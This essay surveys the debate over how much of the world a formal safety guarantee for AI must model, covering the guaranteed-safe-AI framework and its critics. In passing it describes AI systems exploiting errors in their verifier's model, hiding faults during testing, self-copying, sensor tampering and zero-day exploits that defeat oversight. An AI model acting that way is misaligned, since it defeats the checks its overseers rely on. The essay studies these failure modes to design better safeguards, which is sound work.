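# How much of the world a formal safety guarantee for AI must model

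## The parts of a formal safety guarantee and how the dispute began

A formal safety guarantee for an AI system is a mathematical proof that the system will stay within stated limits, or that the chance it will leave them is below a stated number. Engineers already rely on such proofs for some software, including cryptographic protocols and aircraft controllers. Since 2022 a group of researchers has proposed extending them to AI systems that act in the world. A proof about what an AI system does to the world needs a mathematical description of the world, and supporters and critics disagree about how much that description must cover.

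### Why a proof concerns a model

A proof can cover every input to a program, while testing covers only the inputs someone tries. For a program that sorts lists of numbers, a mathematician can use the definition of each instruction to prove that the output will be in order for any list. Those definitions are a mathematical model of a computer, and a real chip may not match them. If the chip has a faulty memory cell, the program may sort a list incorrectly even though the proof is valid.

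Machines that move about in the world have more ways to fail in this way. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which covers AI agents in physical settings, describes a method that converts robot programs into automata (idealised machines that step between states), checks them against safety rules and proves that, under stated assumptions, combinations of the checked programs also obey the rules. However careful the proof, a robot running a verified program can still act unsafely if it misreads its surroundings or if an action has a different effect from the one in the model.

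### Specification, world model and verifier

In May 2024 Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches with three components. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects of the AI system are acceptable. The world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and how the system affects them. The verifier is a procedure that produces a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification in the world model.

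Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the paper, has used a chess program as a toy example. Suppose a developer wants to prove that no opponent can beat the program within a certain number of moves. The specification is that the program is never checkmated in that span. The world model is the rules of chess, which give the starting position, the legal moves and the effect of each move on the board. The verifier works through the possible games. If the program always plays the same move in the same position, the games branch only on the opponent's turns. With about thirty legal moves a turn, three turns by the opponent give about 27,000 lines of play. If the program is not checkmated in any of them, the developer has a proof for that span. People who play against the program to look for weaknesses see only a sample of those lines and may miss one that beats it.

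The verifier has its own world model, which need not match any model of the game the program formed in training. The program may contain nothing that resembles a rulebook.

This model leaves out nearly everything, including who the opponent is, what the pieces are made of, and what the weather is like. It also leaves out the possibility that the opponent secretly swaps a piece, which, unlike the other omissions, could make the program lose. The proof assumes that both sides follow the rules. A condition like this, which a proof relies on but does not establish, is called an environment assumption.

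Some specifications need no world model. A checker can settle "Every output is a move in standard notation" by comparing inputs with outputs, because it concerns only the text that the program produces. "The program is not checkmated" concerns what happens after the output has left the program. The first is an input-output specification, a set of permitted pairs (*x*, *y*), where *y* is the program's response to *x*, and the program alone determines which pairs occur. The second is an outcome specification, a set of permitted histories, each a sequence of states of the world and actions by the program. The program determines the actions, but a world model is needed to determine which states can follow them.

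Most of what people want from a safe AI system concerns outcomes. If an AI system designs drugs, checking that its output is a valid chemical formula is easy but does not protect anyone. It would be more useful to prove that the compound is harmless to swallow, but this requires a model of the human body at a level of detail that did not yet exist, as Skalse acknowledged in the 2024 discussion.

### Soundness and completeness

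A model can be incomplete and still support a guarantee. Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper, distinguishes soundness from completeness in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model is sound if everything that follows from it is true of the real system, and complete if everything true of the real system follows from it. A model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 is incomplete, because it leaves the exact temperature open, but it is enough for a specification that the temperature must stay below 60. Likewise, if a model permits every history that the real system can produce, and perhaps others, then anything that never happens in the model never happens in reality. A simplified model with this property is called a sound over-approximation. In chess, a model in which the opponent may sometimes move twice in a row is sound, since it still permits every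 real game. A model that omits castling is unsound, and a proof based on it could overlook a real defeat. The drawback of permitting extra histories is that the model may contain defeats that no real opponent could bring about, known as spurious counterexamples. In the extreme case, a model that permitted anything at all would be sound, but no program could pass.

### Probability and nondeterminism

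A model can represent an unknown quantity with a probability distribution, or it can let the quantity take any value in a stated set without assigning probabilities, which is called nondeterminism. The chess verifier treats the opponent's moves as nondeterministic, so the guarantee holds against a grandmaster as well as a beginner. If the developer had used the frequencies of moves in past games, the result would have been a probability of losing, valid only for opponents who play like those in the record. Nondeterminism suits cases where nobody can defend a particular number. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) gives the example of a kind of market crash that standard pricing formulas do not account for. But nondeterminism is unworkable if used everywhere. A model that let every molecule in a room move in any way physics permits would include freak concentrations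 of heat that no plan could withstand.

The usual proposal therefore combines the two. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, suggested this in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, writing as davidad. The model contains a set *K* of probability distributions, and the proof has to bound the chance of a violation under the worst of them: for every *P* in *K*, *P*(violation) ≤ *ε*, where *ε* is the risk people are prepared to accept. Dalrymple calls such models "infra-Bayesian", after an extension of ordinary probability theory that represents uncertainty by ranges. They can handle a known factor of unknown likelihood but not a factor that nobody thought to include, a limit that Kolly and Segerie accept.

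### From the Open Agency Architecture to guaranteed safe AI

Davidad's 2022 draft covered much more than proofs. It divided the work of an advanced AI system into learning a world model from scientific data (while asking people what they want), planning with that model, and acting in real time. The aim was to end the period in which advanced AI threatens a global catastrophe, without creating a worse danger.

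The plan depended on several hypotheses, two of which bear directly on how much of the world the model must contain. The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis holds that researchers can train a purely descriptive world model that covers "enough critical dynamics accurately enough" for the plan, and that a group of people can understand it as well as they understand existing science. The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis holds that coarse safety rules are enough. It posits a set of features of the model's histories that people can understand, each scored at zero or below. Scores near zero would imply a high probability that humanity survives, and available technology could keep them there. Kolly and Segerie report davidad's analogy that a person who knows nothing about music can be confident their hearing is safe as long as the sound stays below 80 decibels. They caution that davidad was optimistic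 about rules that would hold for a few weeks until a better solution arrived, and that relying on such rules for decades could be risky.

The remaining hypotheses concern the AI system more than its surroundings. One is that model checking, the automated search through a model's possible histories, can scale to trained AI systems. Another is that training can confine such systems to goals with a time limit. Davidad expected that if any of the hypotheses failed, people would find out before deployment, so the plan would fail without causing a disaster. This expectation is demanding for the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, because an omission from the model can go unnoticed.

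Kolly and Segerie's exposition, which davidad proofread, shows how large a model the plan's supporters had in mind. They compared it to an ultra-realistic video game built on the best scientific models available, something between Google Earth, the simulated city of *GTA-4* and the spaceflight game *Kerbal Space Program*. AI systems not far short of human ability would write it by bringing human knowledge into one formal structure, and people would check it line by line. Building it would be "one of the most ambitious scientific projects in human history", although davidad thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator.

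Even this model would leave some things out. Kolly and Segerie expected it to start at quantum chemistry and work upwards, omitting more fundamental physics, because they thought a system that had passed the checks would be too cautious to interfere with physics experiments. The detail needed would also vary with the task. The model would need the laws of chemistry for a robot doing chemistry in a room, in case of an explosion, but generally not for a robot doing something else there. They could not say how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model would have to simulate, a question that anticipated the later dispute.

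In March 2024 davidad marked the draft as largely outdated and pointed readers to *Safeguarded AI*, his research programme at the British funding agency ARIA. The paper on guaranteed safe AI followed two months later. It kept the proof and the world model but presented them as a general framework, not built around a single grand model. According to Skalse, the model need not be complete, and how detailed it must be depends on the safety specification and the context of use, meaning the task, the setting and the range of outputs for which the system is deployed. The idea has since entered wider research agendas, such as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists verifiable models of how AI systems affect their environment, from probabilistic causal models to sound abstractions of physical laws, and describes them as still challenging to construct.

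### The question in dispute

The dispute took its present form in the comments on a LessWrong forum post that shared the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. A critic wrote that the plan required an interpretable model "as smart as our AI", and that building one was very likely unworkable even with vast amounts of AI labour. Skalse replied that the model only had to predict the variables that matter to the specification, within the range of outputs the AI system might produce. The critic then asked whether predicting those variables would be just as hard as predicting the world.

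For a given safety specification and context of use, the question is what a world model must contain for a proof in the model to justify confidence about the real system, and whether that is a small part of the world or most of it. The answer depends heavily on what "the whole world" means, and people in the debate have used the idea in at least three senses.

Taken literally, it means a complete simulation of every variable, down to the last particle. Nobody in the dispute thinks a guarantee requires this. Davidad's hypothesis required only enough of the critical dynamics, and the exposition of his plan left out fundamental physics. Showing that a complete model is unnecessary therefore does little to answer the critics.

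In a more serious sense, the world to be modelled is every variable that can affect whether the specification holds. These variables are the relevant factors. A sound model has to account for all of them, either in its own description or through an assumption that somebody is prepared to defend. Accounting for a factor requires less than predicting it. For example, an opponent's skill affects whether a chess program loses, but the rules of chess account for it by permitting every legal move, without describing the opponent's psychology. The number of relevant factors therefore matters, and so does the number that a modeller can treat this loosely before the model forbids everything useful.

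The phrase "as smart as our AI" refers to skill at prediction, which is different from breadth and doesn't always accompany it. An almanac that lists the population of every town on Earth is broad but predicts very little. A model whose only task is to tell whether a piece of code hides an exploitable flaw covers a tiny part of the world, yet it may have to be nearly as good at reading code as the AI system that wrote it. Skalse first replied that the model need not match the AI system's skill, but gave a reason that was mostly about breadth, so the two sides were partly arguing about different things.

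Three positions have emerged. Skalse and other supporters of guaranteed safe AI hold that a world model needs to cover only the relevant factors, which for many useful specifications are a small part of the world. Critics hold that for any specification worth proving about a capable AI system, covering the relevant factors requires modeling most of the world or building a model about as capable as the system itself. Others would choose specifications that require modeling little of the world, for instance by accepting an AI system's answers only when they come with a proof of correctness.

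## The view that only the relevant factors need a model

Skalse wrote in a reply in the 2024 thread that the world model needs to cover only the variables that matter to the specification and only the outputs the AI system can produce. The proof still holds if the model is wrong about anything else or leaves it out.

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam, and the specification is that the water never rises above a marked line. The model must include the inflow, the shape of the reservoir and the flow through each gate. It can leave out the price of electricity, because the price does not affect the water level once the gates are set. It can also leave out the effects of outputs the system cannot produce. If the system can only set gate positions, the model does not have to cover what would happen if it wrote persuasive emails to the dam's engineers. A chatbot can output almost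 any text, so the limit on its outputs removes very little from what must be modeled.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues limit the world model to effects "relevant to the safety specification" in the third criterion of their definition of guaranteed safe AI. A developer can therefore leave out most of the world and still meet the definition, but the criterion includes no test for deciding what is relevant.

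### Precedents from engineering

To show that predicting a few variables can be much easier than predicting the world, Skalse pointed to proofs that engineers already produce.

A proof that a cryptographic protocol is unbreakable, given some assumptions, needs no predictive model of the people who use the protocol. They typically appear in the proof only as parties who hold a secret key, and the attacker appears as a program that may do anything within a limit on computing power. The proof leaves out how people treat their keys, so it doesn't protect someone who reads a password aloud to a caller posing as their bank, even though the mathematics is still correct.

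Programmers can also prove that a program will finish within a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory. The proof covers every possible input, so they don't have to predict which ones the program will receive. It doesn't show that the answer is correct, and converting steps into seconds requires an additional model of the processor.

Skalse's remaining example is a bridge that can withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude. Engineers can prove this without modelling the Earth's climate or when earthquakes happen. The magnitude is an environment assumption, and a seismologist has to judge whether a stronger earthquake is likely in the bridge's lifetime. Nora Ammann described how bridge safety has improved in The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a podcast interview with her and Ben Goldhaber, another co-author of the 2024 paper. She said that about a quarter of bridges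 in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that engineers can now put the chance of a particular bridge collapsing below one in a million, provided nobody loads it beyond a stated weight.

A proof can do without a predictive model of something as complicated as a person if engineers limit the ways it can act on the system. An attacker reaches a protocol through messages, and an earthquake reaches a bridge by shaking the ground. Cryptography is the most encouraging case for AI, since its proofs hold against an intelligent opponent who is looking for a gap. Bridges are less encouraging because a capable AI system, unlike a bridge, might find and use whatever the proof's model leaves out.

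For AI systems, Skalse suggested specifications such as "the AI will never copy itself to an external computer" or "the AI will never tamper with this sensor". He thought that the models for these might not need much detail, but accepted that more ambitious specifications might need more. The examples support his view because they concern the machine the AI system runs on and a few objects near it. However, a model for the copying specification would still have to cover every route off the machine, including a technician copying the system to a memory stick.

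### From a bridge to a human body

Skalse then asked why developers who can "factor out a huge amount of complexity" on a small scale should not do so on a medium or large one. Critics would then have to explain what changes with size. But the argument is only as strong as the resemblance between the small cases and the large ones. For example, a program's text determines how many steps the program takes on any input, but no comparable document determines what a medicine does once somebody has swallowed it.

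Skalse's own example of a larger case is an AI system that designs drugs. A verifier could check its compounds against a detailed model of the human body, and the proofs would be useful even if the system had learned a great deal that the model left out. Skalse said that even if such a model had existed in 2024, it would have been too slow to use at scale, but he thought people could plausibly build one with AI tools before very long.

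The example makes a good case that a model can leave much of the world out, since a model of the body needs no geography or economics. But the body is one of the hardest subjects in science, and people differ in their allergies, illnesses and the other medicines they take. Skalse, who did not claim that this part was easy, said that the abilities a world model needs are mostly "narrow but deep", unlike the "wide but shallow" abilities of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

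He gave another reason to think the model could be less capable than the AI system it checks. The number of possible strategies, he argued, generally grows much faster than the complexity of the environment. For example, learning the rules of chess is much easier than learning to play chess well. A model of the rules may easily handle a position that is new to the chess program. Developers could even train a neural network to predict the effect of each move, and use ordinary statistics to bound the fraction of positions in which the network is wrong.

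Skalse himself noted the weak point, that the program might be targeting the model's errors. Suppose the network is wrong in one position in a thousand. The errors would rarely matter if the program's games reached positions at random, but if training has rewarded the program for reaching exactly the positions the network gets wrong, they could come up in every game. A bound on the average error would not limit the damage. The rules of chess are also unusually simple given how hard it is to play well, and it is far from clear that biology or computer security has the same advantage.

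A modeller can also be confident about part of a situation without knowing the whole. Skalse gave the example of a building picked at random on Earth when asked how anyone could act while being cautious across a million hypotheses. The chance that the building has any particular floor plan may be below one in a million, yet it almost certainly has a door and a roof. The modeller doesn't need to know the floor plan if the specification requires only a door, but has to know much more about the building if it requires a fire exit on every storey.

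### Accuracy without exactness

In 2025 Ammann restated the case in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that a guarantee needs accuracy more than exactness. Her terms correspond to soundness and completeness, respectively. For each output *y* of the AI system, let *R*(*y*) be the set of values that the specified variables can take in reality, *M*(*y*) the set that the model permits, and *S* the set that the specification allows. The model is accurate if *R*(*y*) ⊆ *M*(*y*) for every *y* the system might produce. If the verifier also proves *M*(*y*) ⊆ *S*, then *R*(*y*) ⊆ *S*, so the real system is safe.

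*M*(*y*) can be much larger than *R*(*y*), but the excess makes it harder to prove that the system meets the specification. Ammann's model that permits any temperature below 50 was enough for a limit of 60. If the limit were 40, the same model would be just as accurate, but the proof would fail even for a system that never went above 30. Her argument works best where there is a wide margin between what the system does and what the specification allows, because the model's inexactness takes up part of that margin.

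Her other example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the paddle. According to Ammann, the developers used three extra springs instead of modelling the rubber in full, and this was good enough for the robot to beat most humans. She acknowledged that this abstraction has no certified error bound, meaning that nobody has proved how far the simulated bounce can depart from the real one. The example therefore shows that a simple model can be useful, but not that it can support a proof.

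The developers' own paper, *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024), describes modelling the rubber as two spring-and-damper joints at right angles, but no single setting fitted every stroke. The damping fitted to real contacts was about −103 for balls with underspin and about zero for balls with topspin, so the simulator had to switch between two settings according to the incoming ball's spin. Control programs trained without the switch did much worse against real topspin than in simulation, and closing the gap took further training and, for some programs, an added neural network layer. The finished robot won 13 of 29 matches, beating every beginner and 55% of the intermediate players but losing to all of the most advanced ones.

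D'Ambrosio and colleagues also trained the robot only on balls like those people had hit in recorded play. Earlier work had drawn position, speed and spin independently from wide ranges, which wasted training on balls that no amateur would hit. Excluding those balls makes training more efficient, but a guarantee against any opponent would have to cover them too, or include a proof that nobody can hit them.

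Sony's table-tennis robot, Ace, shows that a simple model can become inadequate as opponents improve. Conti, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis*, accept that the usual simple models work well enough in easier settings. At professional level, the ball reaches 35 metres a second and about 160 turns a second, and a skilled opponent will look for any conditions the model gets wrong. They used data from 277 games to let drag and lift vary with speed and spin, and added a neural network to correct the racket model. Their median error in predicting where the ball would land was 59% lower than with the standard model. According to Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026), Ace lost both of its matches against professionals in April 2025, but beat professionals in December 2025 and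 March 2026.

Ace is evidence for both sides of the argument. The improved model still covers only a ball, the air, a table and a racket, so playing a far stronger opponent did not require modelling more of the world. Conti and colleagues could tolerate poor estimates of drag on slow balls, because errors there hardly change the ball's path and give an opponent nothing to exploit. This is the kind of reasoned omission Skalse has in mind. But those few things had to be modelled much more closely once an opponent was searching for mistakes in the model. A safety guarantee also has to hold before the first failure, so it can't rely on learning from failures as a robot can after losing a point.

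### How rigorous the model must be and where it can stop

The 2024 paper ranks world models on six levels of rigour, and a developer may use different levels for different parts of one system. At the lowest level, there is no explicit model, and the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training. Ammann described some of the higher levels in The Cognitive Revolution interview. At one level, the model may come largely from data but must agree with the best scientific theories. At a higher level, experts may check a mathematical model piece by piece. A still more demanding level requires the model to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, which Ammann thought might be feasible for hardware components, such as tamper-proof ones.

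Mixing levels makes the project more practical, since nobody has to derive a whole power station from physics. But a guarantee is only as reliable as the weakest model it depends on. If engineers derive the behaviour of the dam's gates from physics but take the rainfall from a black-box forecast, the proof that the water stays below the line is only as trustworthy as the forecast. The rigorous gate model helps only with specifications about the gates.

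The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked how far the world model should extend. He said a self-driving car clearly should not predict what each pedestrian will contribute to society, but he found it much harder to see where the model should end for an open-ended agent whose job is to make money or do science. Ammann replied that the framework, at least at the start, is for specific domains such as power grids and nuclear plants, not for chatbots. She accepted that these domains are not isolated, since people work in them and other systems act on them. Her solution was to put uncertainty at the boundary, so that the model allows for outside influences without explaining them.

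Some influences are easy to bound without modelling their causes. A model of a power grid can let demand take any value up to the capacity of the lines, without explaining why people use electricity. It is harder to bound the actions of an operator whom someone has talked into disabling a safety system. If the model lets the operator do anything, it allows too many disasters for any safety proof to succeed, but tighter limits require some knowledge of how operators behave.

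Goldhaber was more ambitious and thought chatbots were out of reach only for now. He proposed an "oil spot strategy" of starting where models are easiest to build, such as software and physical infrastructure, and letting the modelled areas spread and join. He was unsure whether world models or safety specifications would be the greater obstacle. His strategy only starts narrow, so it eventually needs Skalse's step from small to large to succeed, whereas Ammann's version could be useful even if that step fails.

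*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* sets narrower limits on the approach. It suits domains that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate. It does not suit problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out across a crowd. In a chaotic system, if uncertainty about a quantity doubles every day, a millimetre becomes a metre in ten days, and a model that began with tight bounds soon allows almost any outcome. Short time horizons help, and the paper favours guarantees that expire unless the verifier renews them.

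Over-caution is also a risk in domains that science only partly understands. On the podcast, Ammann described a toxicity model that is trivially safe because its predictions are uncertain for every compound, so it rejects them all. Goldhaber added that a world model built from his own schoolroom biology would yield hardly any guarantee. Both expected better science to narrow the uncertainty. Ammann's proposal for screening DNA involves the same trade-off, since it would block some helpful gene therapies along with dangerous viruses.

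### The argument step by step

The case rests on six premises, and critics do not reject them all.

1. *A safety specification concerns a limited set of variables, and the AI system can produce only a limited range of outputs.* This is plausible for a dam controller. Ammann herself does not expect it to work for chatbots.
2. *The proof needs the world model to be accurate only about those variables and over that range.* Critics have little quarrel with this, which follows from what a proof is.
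3. *Bounds can take the place of exact predictions.* Critics dispute this in part. Andrew Dickson, whom Ammann quotes, holds that a guarantee about the world needs detailed and complete data on its starting conditions. She answers that only a deterministic model needs complete data, which is right as long as the bounds stay tight over the period in question.
4. *For many useful specifications, few factors can affect the variables concerned.* The critic in the 2024 thread denies this, on the ground that almost anything may influence a specified variable through intermediate steps.
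5. *A model cautious enough to be accurate will still permit useful action.* The same critic denies this for tasks such as telling safe code from code with a hidden flaw, where a weak model would have to reject everything.
6. *Modellers can tell whether they have covered all the relevant factors.* The computer scientist Tom Dietterich denies this for open environments. In a comment that Ammann quotes, he argues that proving safety there would require people to measure their own ignorance perfectly, which is impossible.

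If all six premises hold, a developer can prove useful things about a capable AI system without modelling most of the world. Skalse's precedents satisfy them because engineers designed the protocol, the program and the bridge so that few things could affect the property they wanted to prove. The premises about the number of factors and about noticing omissions are much less certain to hold for a human body or an economy, which nobody designed to be easy to analyse.

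### Whether every safety method assumes as much

Replying to people who distrust guarantees about models, Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that any strategy for making AI safe must rely on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong. She doubts that guaranteed safe AI needs more assumptions than its rivals, or more contentious ones, and thinks it has the advantage of stating them openly.

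If developers test an AI system *n* times without a failure, and the trials are independent and resemble deployment, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. The result also depends on deployment resembling the tests, and Skalse has allowed that an assumption of this kind could itself count as a very simple world model. The assumption is fragile for advanced AI. As Ammann pointed out on The Cognitive Revolution, a system may hide its faults during testing, or change the world so much that the tests no longer represent it.

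A proof can reach one in a million without millions of trials, but it needs a different assumption. Let *ε* be the risk of a violation that the verifier has proved, provided the world model is sound, and let *δ* be the probability that the model is unsound. Then

*P*(violation) ≤ *ε* + *δ*.

If *ε* is one in a million and *δ* is one in a hundred, the bound on total risk is about one in a hundred, and a better proof would barely lower it. A detailed model can have a large *δ* even when each part looks reliable. With 200 independent assumptions, each 99.9% likely to be true, the chance that all hold is about 82%. An unsound model doesn't necessarily lead to an accident, but the proof no longer rules one out.

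Tests also differ from proofs in that they can expose a system to factors nobody thought of, though they may miss rare conditions. A robot on trial in a real kitchen will encounter wet floors even if its developers never considered them, whereas a proof accounts for wet floors only if somebody included them in the model.

Openness helps, but only to a degree. Experts can examine a written equation and object to it, which they cannot easily do with an assumption buried in training data. But they are less likely to notice that an equation is missing. Skalse also expects that competitive systems may need some parts that people cannot interpret. If so, some assumptions will stay hidden in this approach too.

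Ammann claims only that guaranteed safe AI deserves serious investment. Her reply that other methods also make assumptions is a fair defense of that claim, since critics cannot dismiss the approach merely because it makes assumptions. But the reply is not evidence that *δ* is small, and the verifier cannot provide such evidence because it works entirely inside the model.

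## The view that the relevant factors bring in most of the world

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned Skalse in 2024. He accepted that checking an AI system's outputs can improve safety where suitable checks exist, for instance by making the system prove that its code does not leak secrets through side channels such as timing. But he doubted that a purpose-built world model would extend such checks very far. Other critics share this doubt for different reasons, so answering one of them often does not answer the others.

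### Influence through intermediate variables

In the thread about the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, Greenblatt asked whether predicting the variables in a safety specification would "contain all of the difficulty of predicting the world", because any number of intermediate variables can lie between an AI system's output and the variable that matters.

Suppose an AI system does the purchasing for a water company, and the specification is that nobody falls ill from the tap water. The specification mentions only one variable, the number of people who fall ill. If the system changes its chlorine supplier, that number depends on the quality of the new product, how the plant's staff handle it and whether a strike delays deliveries. Each of those has its own causes. If every variable had three direct causes and no two shared a cause, the tenth step back would reach 3¹⁰, or 59,049, variables.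 Real causes overlap, so the true count is lower, but a specification with one variable can still have a very large number of relevant factors.

Greenblatt compared Skalse's position to a proposal about language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Suppose someone tries to make an interpretable predictor easier to build by requiring it to match the AI system only on scientific papers in lower case. Ignoring capital letters saves almost no work, and a scientific paper may be about anything from enzymes to elections. To predict the number that follows "the treatment reduced mortality by", the predictor needs information about the disease, the drug and the patients. Greenblatt concluded that the restricted task is just as hard as the full one. He thinks the same is true of modelling only the safety variables, which may be few but depend on a great many processes.

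The comparison sets a higher standard than a safety proof has to meet, because a text predictor has to pick out the right word, while a proof only has to exclude unacceptable outcomes. A reader who knows very little science can rule out that the next sentence of an English paper will be in Finnish. The engineering precedents that Skalse gave in reply all exclude outcomes without predicting what will happen. A bound can also remove the need to model earlier causes. If a valve shuts off the water whenever the chlorine level leaves a safe range, the proof has to model the valve and its sensor, but not the supplier or the strike.

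Many factors are therefore relevant through mediation, but a modeller need not predict each one. The argument that the relevant factors bring in most of the world is much stronger where there is nowhere to put a valve. A commenter raised such a case with davidad. The commenter argued that an AI system cannot achieve anything without doing many things that have butterfly effects on the future, so the rules must permit those effects while forbidding the system to "propagandize to humans". The commenter could not see how to do both. Davidad has said that he does not expect existing model-checking methods to scale well, and that the hard part is a good framework for composing world models, which he wanted researchers to work on first. In this plan for building a large model, he does not dispute that the model would have to be large.

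### Why the model may have to be as capable as the AI system

A model can cover a small subject and still be very hard to build. Responding to Kolly and Segerie's account of davidad's plan, Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, gave the example of a very modest guarantee that a screen will correctly show which Python program is running on his machine. An AI system could defeat this guarantee with a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maintainers. Roger asked whether the world model would have to contain every possible zero-day, or somebody would have to verify all the software and hardware. He added that if verified computers cost much more than ordinary ones, that would count against davidad's estimate that the project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

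Greenblatt used the example to make a general argument. If an AI system writes code, a world model has to distinguish code with a zero-day from safe code. Otherwise, a cautious verifier will block all code. Greenblatt thought making this distinction probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI system has.

Caution does not help because a weak model represents some different programs identically. If one of these programs is safe and another is flawed, a sound verifier must reject both, however rare the flawed one is. A probabilistic guarantee could tolerate rare flaws, but not if the AI system seeks them out, as Skalse's chess program might seek out its model's errors. In Ammann's temperature example, a rough model was good enough because the specification left a gap between 50 and 60 degrees, but safe and flawed code may differ by a single character.

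Roger also cites some evidence that hidden flaws are hard to find. According to an account he quotes, the US National Security Agency invited James Gosler in 1987 to teach its analysts about software vulnerabilities, and none of them could detect the malicious code he had put into a program of only 3,000 lines. Roger concluded from a book on the zero-day market that a very skilled author can hide flaws in short programs from less skilled specialists, even when they search for days. He later acknowledged that such an old anecdote may be uninformative about the current balance between attack and defence. The analysts were also reading code and had no proof to check.

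When code comes with a proof, the definition of the programming language serves as a small, exact world model. The hard part is reasoning from that definition to the conclusion that a particular program has no flaw, which is work for the verifier. Finding such a proof can take great skill but checking it takes little, so the AI system that wrote the code could also supply the proof. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, described such an arrangement in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and expected AI to make verified software and hardware widely available. The capability argument is therefore weaker for code than Greenblatt's example suggests, as long as somebody can write down what counts as a flaw and the hardware behaves as described. It is stronger for a subject like persuasion, which has no equivalent of a language definition.

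Omohundro drew the opposite lesson from the cleverness of AI systems, arguing that because they are likely to find and exploit every vulnerability, a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. This is a good reason to want proofs, but it has no bearing on whether people can build the models the proofs need.

Someone replying to Roger suggested verifying the AI system's actions instead of the computer. The verifier would reject any action that the world model could not rule out as an attempt to exploit a zero-day, so it would not have to show that the computer contains none. Training would push the system towards simpler, more easily verified actions. Roger agreed that bounds on single actions seem easier to get, but he knew of no method with few enough false alarms to compete with unverified systems. The person replying conceded that nobody knew how much useful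 work a system verified this way could still do.

If the world model has to be about as capable as the AI system, developers could try to train one. Skalse mentioned a black-box model that directly predicts the variables in a definition of harm. Greenblatt answered that people can always train a model to predict whether a diamond is still in a vault, using examples they can label. But its answers may be wrong in cases that people cannot label, such as a theft too clever for them to recognise. Skalse said he meant a narrower use, in which the model supports proofs only about situations that resemble its training data. That restriction makes the model more trustworthy but excludes many of the novel situations for which people want a guarantee.

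Greenblatt also pointed out that a trustworthy model of this kind would be valuable without any proof. If developers had a second AI system as capable as the first, and knew it was not secretly pursuing its own aims, they could use it to monitor the first. This would remove much of the danger before the verifier was used.

A very capable model would also be hard to use in a proof. Greenblatt expected detailed simulations to need too much computation to run on many inputs, and he was very sceptical that anyone could prove much about their predictions. Skalse agreed that this was likely to be hard but did not think it unworkable, since engineers already verify software that operates in complex settings and he expected AI systems to make the work substantially easier.

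### Whether a smaller model would add anything

Supporters say that some specifications need only a modest model. Greenblatt asked what such a model, even if it were enough, would let people check that they cannot already check with formal analysis for software and established methods for designing bridges. He asked Skalse to imagine a world model as smart as GPT-3 that was "magically interpretable", and said he saw no use for it. He said a useful model would have to be smarter or have "a wildly different capability profile". He could not think of a plausible case in which a model greatly extended what people can check without being very smart.

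Supporters therefore face a dilemma, because existing tools can probably do the job of a simple model, while a model that can check things those tools cannot may be about as hard to build as the AI system. That model would also have to be interpretable.

Skalse agreed that an interpretable GPT-3 would be of little use for proving safety properties, though he thought it would teach researchers a lot about how to program cognitive abilities. He answered the dilemma by saying that people need narrow but deep models, like his proposed model of the human body. This is a way out, because Greenblatt had left open the possibility of models with a different capability profile. A model of how the liver breaks down drugs could be far better at that task than any general-purpose AI system and useless for everything else. It would also go beyond existing tools, which cannot prove that a new compound is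 harmless. Skalse's answer does not establish that anyone can make such a model accurate enough for a proof, so the remaining question is which sciences can provide one.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users, has made a related complaint. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that he likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. In the comments on Ammann's post, he wrote that supporters describe the approach as suited to closed, well-understood domains, which exclude natural language, when they discuss feasibility, but argue for its importance by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He acknowledged that these claims often come from different people. Even so, evidence that the approach works for a railway does not show that it can provide the guarantees needed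 for a general-purpose chatbot.

Supporters can reply that modest guarantees are still worth having. Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers could reuse a world model and specification across many AI systems, which would spread the cost. She adds that partial success would help secure critical infrastructure against accidents, misuse and rogue AI. One critic in the comments answered that better software security would be great but is "not really an AI safety agenda", then clarified that it could be part of one. Another commenter considered security essential because a hostile state could otherwise steal a powerful AI system from its developer. These benefits come from protecting things that people or AI systems might attack. Greenblatt asked about checking what a capable AI system produces, and supporters still need an example of a feasible, new model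 for that purpose.

### Complexity, starting conditions and other people's minds

Andrew Dickson's 2024 critique, to which Ammann was replying, argues that all the most serious threats eventually involve an AI system interacting with complex surroundings, including people. Precise predictions would therefore require precise models of human bodies and minds. For example, Dickson says that to predict precisely whether a new virus would harm people, scientists would have to simulate it in a body of about 36 trillion cells over a number of years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind, from the University of Illinois, covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

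Even with perfect equations, a simulation needs data on its starting state. Dickson cites a project at Google, completed in 2024, that mapped about a millionth of a human brain. It took several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At the same level of detail, a map of a whole brain would require about 1.4 million petabytes and would describe one person at one moment.

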